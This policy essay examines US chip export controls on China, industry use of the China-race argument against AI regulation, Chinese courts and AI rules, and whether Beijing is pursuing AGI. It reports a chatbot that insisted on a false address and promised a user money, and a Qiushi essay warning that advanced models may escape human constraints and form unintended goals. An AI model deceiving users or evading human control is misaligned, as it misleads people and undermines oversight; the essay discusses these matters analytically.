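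More effort also doesn't guarantee much output. American limits on Nvidia send customers to Huawei, but the limits on chip-making machines and memory hold back Huawei's production. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that Huawei can't catch Nvidia. He rejects the remark by Huang, who has chips to sell in China, that the country is "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking.

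Rhodium has estimated how the two effects combine. It compares all the AI compute installed in the United States with all the compute Chinese firms can use, including what they rent. In one scenario, Trump makes deals and lets Chinese firms rent from big American cloud companies. In the other, the government stops smuggling and renting and withdraws the H200 licences. These are the American leads it projects for 2030:

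| Chinese chip production | Deal-making | Strict controls |
|---|---|---|
| Grows slowly | 5 times | 17 times |
| Grows fast | 3 times | 5 times |

Strict controls leave the United States further ahead in both rows, but the advantage is large only if Chinese factories struggle. If the critics are entirely right that strict controls make those factories succeed, the comparison is between deal-making with slow growth and strict controls with fast growth, and the US lead is fivefold in both cases.

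The two leads would still not be worth the same to Washington. Under deal-making, American companies would hold much of China's compute and could switch it off, while under strict controls China would own factories that nobody could take away. Deal-making is roughly the bet Huang and his allies want to make. But strict controls would bring their benefit earlier, raising the projected lead in 2027 from six times to twelve. People who expect AI to take over AI research within a few years, as Anthropic does, care most about that early lead.

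### Do the controls still serve security once they are for sale?

Jake Sullivan told The Wire China (2025) that limits on AI chips and chip-making equipment "should not be up for negotiation". His objection is hard to answer where allies are concerned, because the controls depend on the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, whose companies lose Chinese sales by complying. Chatham House notes that Washington persuaded those governments by appealing to security, and it expects that appeal to be less persuasive now that Nvidia can pay for an exception. European officials also worried that Washington might press ASML to move production to the United States, much as Costigan and Powers-Riggs had described it pressing TSMC.

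Bargaining with chip controls has some merit. Beijing's limits on rare earths and other minerals have turned export controls into what the Asia Society calls "a two-way leverage contest". If China can shut American factories by withholding magnets, allowing it to buy a middling chip to keep them open may be a sensible security decision. This argument justifies the July trade over magnets much better than the August payment, which won no concessions from China.

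The November rule tightened controls just before a summit at which the administration could have offered to loosen them, which is evidence that it hasn't made every control negotiable. Even so, the Megaspeed affair suggests that a company with enough influence may be able to delay enforcement without a formal deal. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accuse Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit" and want legislators to step in.

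Several bills would do so. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to fit advanced chips with a way to verify their location, so that a processor sold to Malaysia could not be moved to Shenzhen undetected. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block chip sales to China as it can block arms sales. This would take the final decision away from the president, who wants to trade. In early December 2026 Congress was considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill, and its leaders were waiting to hear whether Trump would accept them.

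## Does calling AI a race harm policy?

The rivalry with China also affects the rules for AI inside the United States. In May 2026 Trump was due to sign an order that included voluntary government testing of powerful new models 90 days before their release. He called off the signing hours beforehand. "We're leading China," he told reporters, and he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. The order he signed two weeks later cut the period to 30 days. In *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, Sheehan (2026) describes competition with China as the constant refrain of people who oppose AI regulation.

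Costigan objects to that refrain. Spelled out, the argument behind it is:

1. China is racing to build AGI.
2. Regulation would slow American developers.
3. The first country to reach AGI gains a lasting advantage.
4. So the United States should not regulate AI.

People in Washington call this lasting advantage a "decisive strategic advantage", a term the Lowy Institute traces to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Not everyone who believes in it opposes regulation. According to Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, Jake Sullivan and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, both think whoever gets to AGI first will probably win. They conclude that Washington should keep powerful chips from China, which requires more government intervention.

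Judging by their titles and subtitles alone, three of Costigan's newsletter posts address parts of this argument. "Every Great Tech Hub Needs Regulation" (25 September 2025) challenges the idea that regulation holds an industry back. She writes in the subtitle that Hangzhou's courts are trying to control generative AI "while encouraging its continued local development". "'China' Remains AI Firms' Preferred Excuse To Downplay AI Safety" (8 December 2025) is about the motives of the companies that use the argument. In "AGI Later, AI Prudence Now" (24 March 2026), she denies that China is racing: "Beijing is not on board with the race to AGI, however defined." She does not dispute in any of the three titles or subtitles that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. She has written about all three subjects at greater length elsewhere.

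### Hangzhou's courts

DeepSeek and Alibaba are both based in Hangzhou, so the city is a good place to look for damage from regulation. Its intermediate court issued guidance on AI and intellectual property in August 2025. MLex's *Hangzhou court's new guidelines target IP challenges in AI development* (2025) links the guidance to the city's ambition to become a national AI hub. The court wanted clear standards on copyright and trade secrets, and warned against using "technological neutrality" to justify ignoring risks to the public.

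Hangzhou judges have ruled both for and against AI companies. In September 2024 the city's Internet Court held a platform partly responsible for copyright infringement for helping users make images of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, and profiting from them, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. In January 2026 the same court rejected a claim by a user who had been given the wrong address for a university campus by a chatbot. The chatbot had insisted it was right and "promised" 100,000 yuan if it wasn't. Liang, a lawyer who analysed the judgment, says Chinese courts now hold a developer liable for a false answer only if the developer was at fault.

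Costigan, in *Copyrighting, Right*, describes a similar balance in other Chinese cities. A man surnamed Li used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make pictures of a woman, and someone else reposted them without credit. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court decided that Li's pictures qualified for copyright. He had asked for 5,000 yuan and got 500, plus a public apology. One of the judges later explained that protecting such pictures would encourage people to use AI tools and help developers make money. Costigan concludes that China, like America, has a large AI industry to protect, and still hasn't given up on copyright "for the little guy". She also criticises parts of Chinese regulation, such as a ban on spreading "rumors", which the authorities can use for censorship.

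These cases show that courts can rule against AI companies without driving the industry away. But they are weak evidence about the cost of safety rules, because Li's award was worth about $70 and the judge wanted to help the industry. Delaying a new model for months of safety tests could cost a developer much more.

### Did heavier rules hold China back?

China's national regulations are a better test. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, says that China has had the world's most burdensome AI rules for four years and has largely caught up with the United States in that time. The most important rule, which took effect in 2023, requires developers to register models meant for the public and test them before release, partly by asking thousands of questions about sensitive political and social topics. A model must give "correct" answers to at least 90 percent of these questions.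 Developers must also screen their training data.

The rules made some companies wait months for approval and led others to give up on generative AI and turn to industrial uses. Chinese models caught up anyway, but we can't know how good they would be if developers had been free to release them sooner. Sheehan thinks talent, capital and computing power matter far more than policy, and he doesn't claim that regulation caused the recovery. He also thinks capital and computing power have helped American companies regain some of their lead.

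If he is right, modest American rules are unlikely to decide who leads. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* makes the same point about safety rules, even assuming that AI will matter enormously. It concludes that the effect of such rules on the race is "so small that even the sign is uncertain".

Sheehan describes China's AI rules as heavy, but Zhang (2024), a legal scholar, argues that they offer the public little protection and mainly signal to companies that the government wants growth. Both can be right if Beijing is strict about political content and lenient about much else. In that case, Americans can learn less from China's experience about the tests they are debating for cyberattacks and other dangers. Sheehan answers that the serious American proposals would still demand far less of companies than China does.

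Zhang's comment in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection Costigan co-edited, gives the best support for her title about tech hubs. Driverless taxis can't operate on public roads until the law changes on who may drive and who pays after a crash. Chinese regulators approved trials and wrote such rules early, and robotaxis now operate in more than 20 Chinese cities, compared with six in the United States. Regulation helped the technology spread in this case, but we can learn little from it about the drawbacks of restricting an AI model that a company could otherwise release immediately.

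### Who uses the China argument

Costigan had written about companies' motives in *Why Do We Need AGI?*, months before her December post. It describes an in-flight advert she saw from American Edge, a Meta-backed group that campaigns against technology regulation. In another of the group's adverts, the owner of a small coffee company in Seattle warns that politicians who create fear about AI will help China "leap ahead". Costigan thinks AI executives have a reason to talk like this, because the threat of China helps them raise money for AGI.

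Her stronger objection is that if companies block regulation, "one or two billionaires" will control AGI, and the US government won't. The argument against regulation depends on the assumption that if an American company reaches AGI first, America does too. That doesn't follow unless the public has some authority over the company.

The history of the race framing supports her suspicion about motives. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates the fear of falling behind China to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, Mark Zuckerberg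 told the Senate that restricting facial recognition could make America fall behind China.

Opponents of specific bills later used the argument regularly. In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". The next year, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its suggestions for Trump's AI Action Plan. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* found that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek's success to justify policies they had lobbied for before DeepSeek was widely known. This is the best evidence for Costigan's word "excuse", since DeepSeek can't have been the original reason for those policies.

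Transformer also has a stake in this debate. It discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, supports work on the risks of advanced AI. Its history covers that side too. Anthropic cites the race when it asks for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia says America "wins" by selling its technology to the world. A company can be right about China and still profit from saying so, but when companies use the same threat to argue for opposite policies, Washington should ask each of them for evidence that its policy would help.

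### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

Costigan analysed Beijing's approach to AGI in the DigiChina collection in March 2026, the same month as her post. The government's annual work report didn't mention AGI, and the five-year plan only encouraged the "exploration of development pathways" towards it. She adds that the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, literally means "general-purpose" AI, which suggests a tool with many uses more than a machine that thinks like a person. She infers that Beijing treats AGI as a worthwhile long-term goal for researchers and wants companies to focus on applying today's AI. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) also called the five-year plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued".

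Other analysts give more weight to the same half-sentence. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. Johnson (2025) had already argued in the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* that AGI was a top priority for the Party, citing policy documents going back to 2017 and a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing.

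Money and chips are better evidence than wording, and they support Costigan's view. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a debate between a believer and a sceptic, includes a Chinese ministry's funding round that listed AGI as a focus. The data centres described in the round were to have just 1,024 AI chips each, and the ministry grouped AGI with the metaverse. Transformer notes that Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would need.

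Some Chinese companies, however, appear to be pursuing AGI. For *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) interviewed a dozen experts, who were less sure than before that China wasn't pursuing it. A leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to building it. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Moonshot had the same goal and that other Chinese labs talk about self-improving AI. Some Chinese researchers have a slower route in mind, in which AI learns from the physical world through robots.

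Costigan mentioned Liang's ambition in March, and her claim was about Beijing. But companies are doing most of the racing in the United States too. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) argued that the real race was between American companies, which used Chinese AGI as their justification. That argument is harder to maintain now that at least two leading Chinese labs want to build AGI, though they have much less money. Zhipu, another Chinese lab, had raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

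In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on global AI governance warning that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints (Qing Yuan, 2026, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*). Qing writes that during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, AI could develop goals that people never intended and threaten human survival. *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), a shorter companion article in *Qiushi*, proposes remedies that include safety limits nobody may cross and keeping AI under human control. The journal also supports leaving industry room to experiment.

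The essay fits Costigan's word "prudence", but it fits less well with the idea that Beijing sees AGI as a distant research topic, because a government that expects an intelligence explosion has a reason to want control of it. *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), published only five months earlier in another Party journal, Hongqi Wengao, described AI as a new tool of production with no mind of its own. Yet it also called for China to move from following other countries to leading them. These journal articles don't commit the government to anything. In 2025, the Carnegie Endowment found that the main job of China's counterpart to the American and British AI safety institutes was to represent China in international discussions.

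### If a lead matters anyway

The argument would lose little if its defenders dropped the claim that China is racing. If the first country to reach AGI gains a lasting advantage, the United States has to worry about any rival that could get there first, whatever that rival intends. Chorzempa says Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers, and a follower can take the lead when the country in front slows down. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington*, asks readers to imagine that a Chinese company had unveiled a breakthrough AI model in late 2022. That would have alarmed Washington even if nobody in Beijing had planned a race.

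Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon strengthen this reply. Costigan cites two in the DigiChina collection, both from heads of American labs. In January 2026 Amodei said that an equivalent of AGI could arrive within 12 to 24 months, and in February Altman called AGI "a near-term thing". She points out that such men stand to gain whether or not they meet their deadlines. But if they are right, even a few months' delay could matter, and we can learn little from Beijing's plans for 2030 about who will be ahead when AGI arrives. Costigan does not rule this out. She wrote in March that rejecting AGI altogether is "almost as extreme" as insisting that it is about to arrive.

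If the same forecasts are right, safety rules are also more urgent, because there is less time to discover that a model is dangerous. How much a rule would reduce the lead depends on what it restricts. If the government tests a model for 30 days before its public release, the company can still use it internally, including for research on the next model. Limits on training or internal use would reduce the lead more. Trump objected to the May order as if a small delay to release threatened America's whole position.

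Any lasting advantage from leading in AI is also uncertain. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AI development has no finish line and no single threshold that would make a country all-powerful. Sheehan told Thompson that nuclear security specialists find it very hard to believe that superintelligence would let China disable America's nuclear forces.

He does accept that the two countries are in something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each has a reason to keep going although both would be safer if both slowed down. To get out of it, each would need some trust that the other would slow down too, and the race framing makes that trust harder to build. Samm Sacks, a researcher at New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when Trump's AI Action Plan came out. The plan opens by saying the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. One Chinese participant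 said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.
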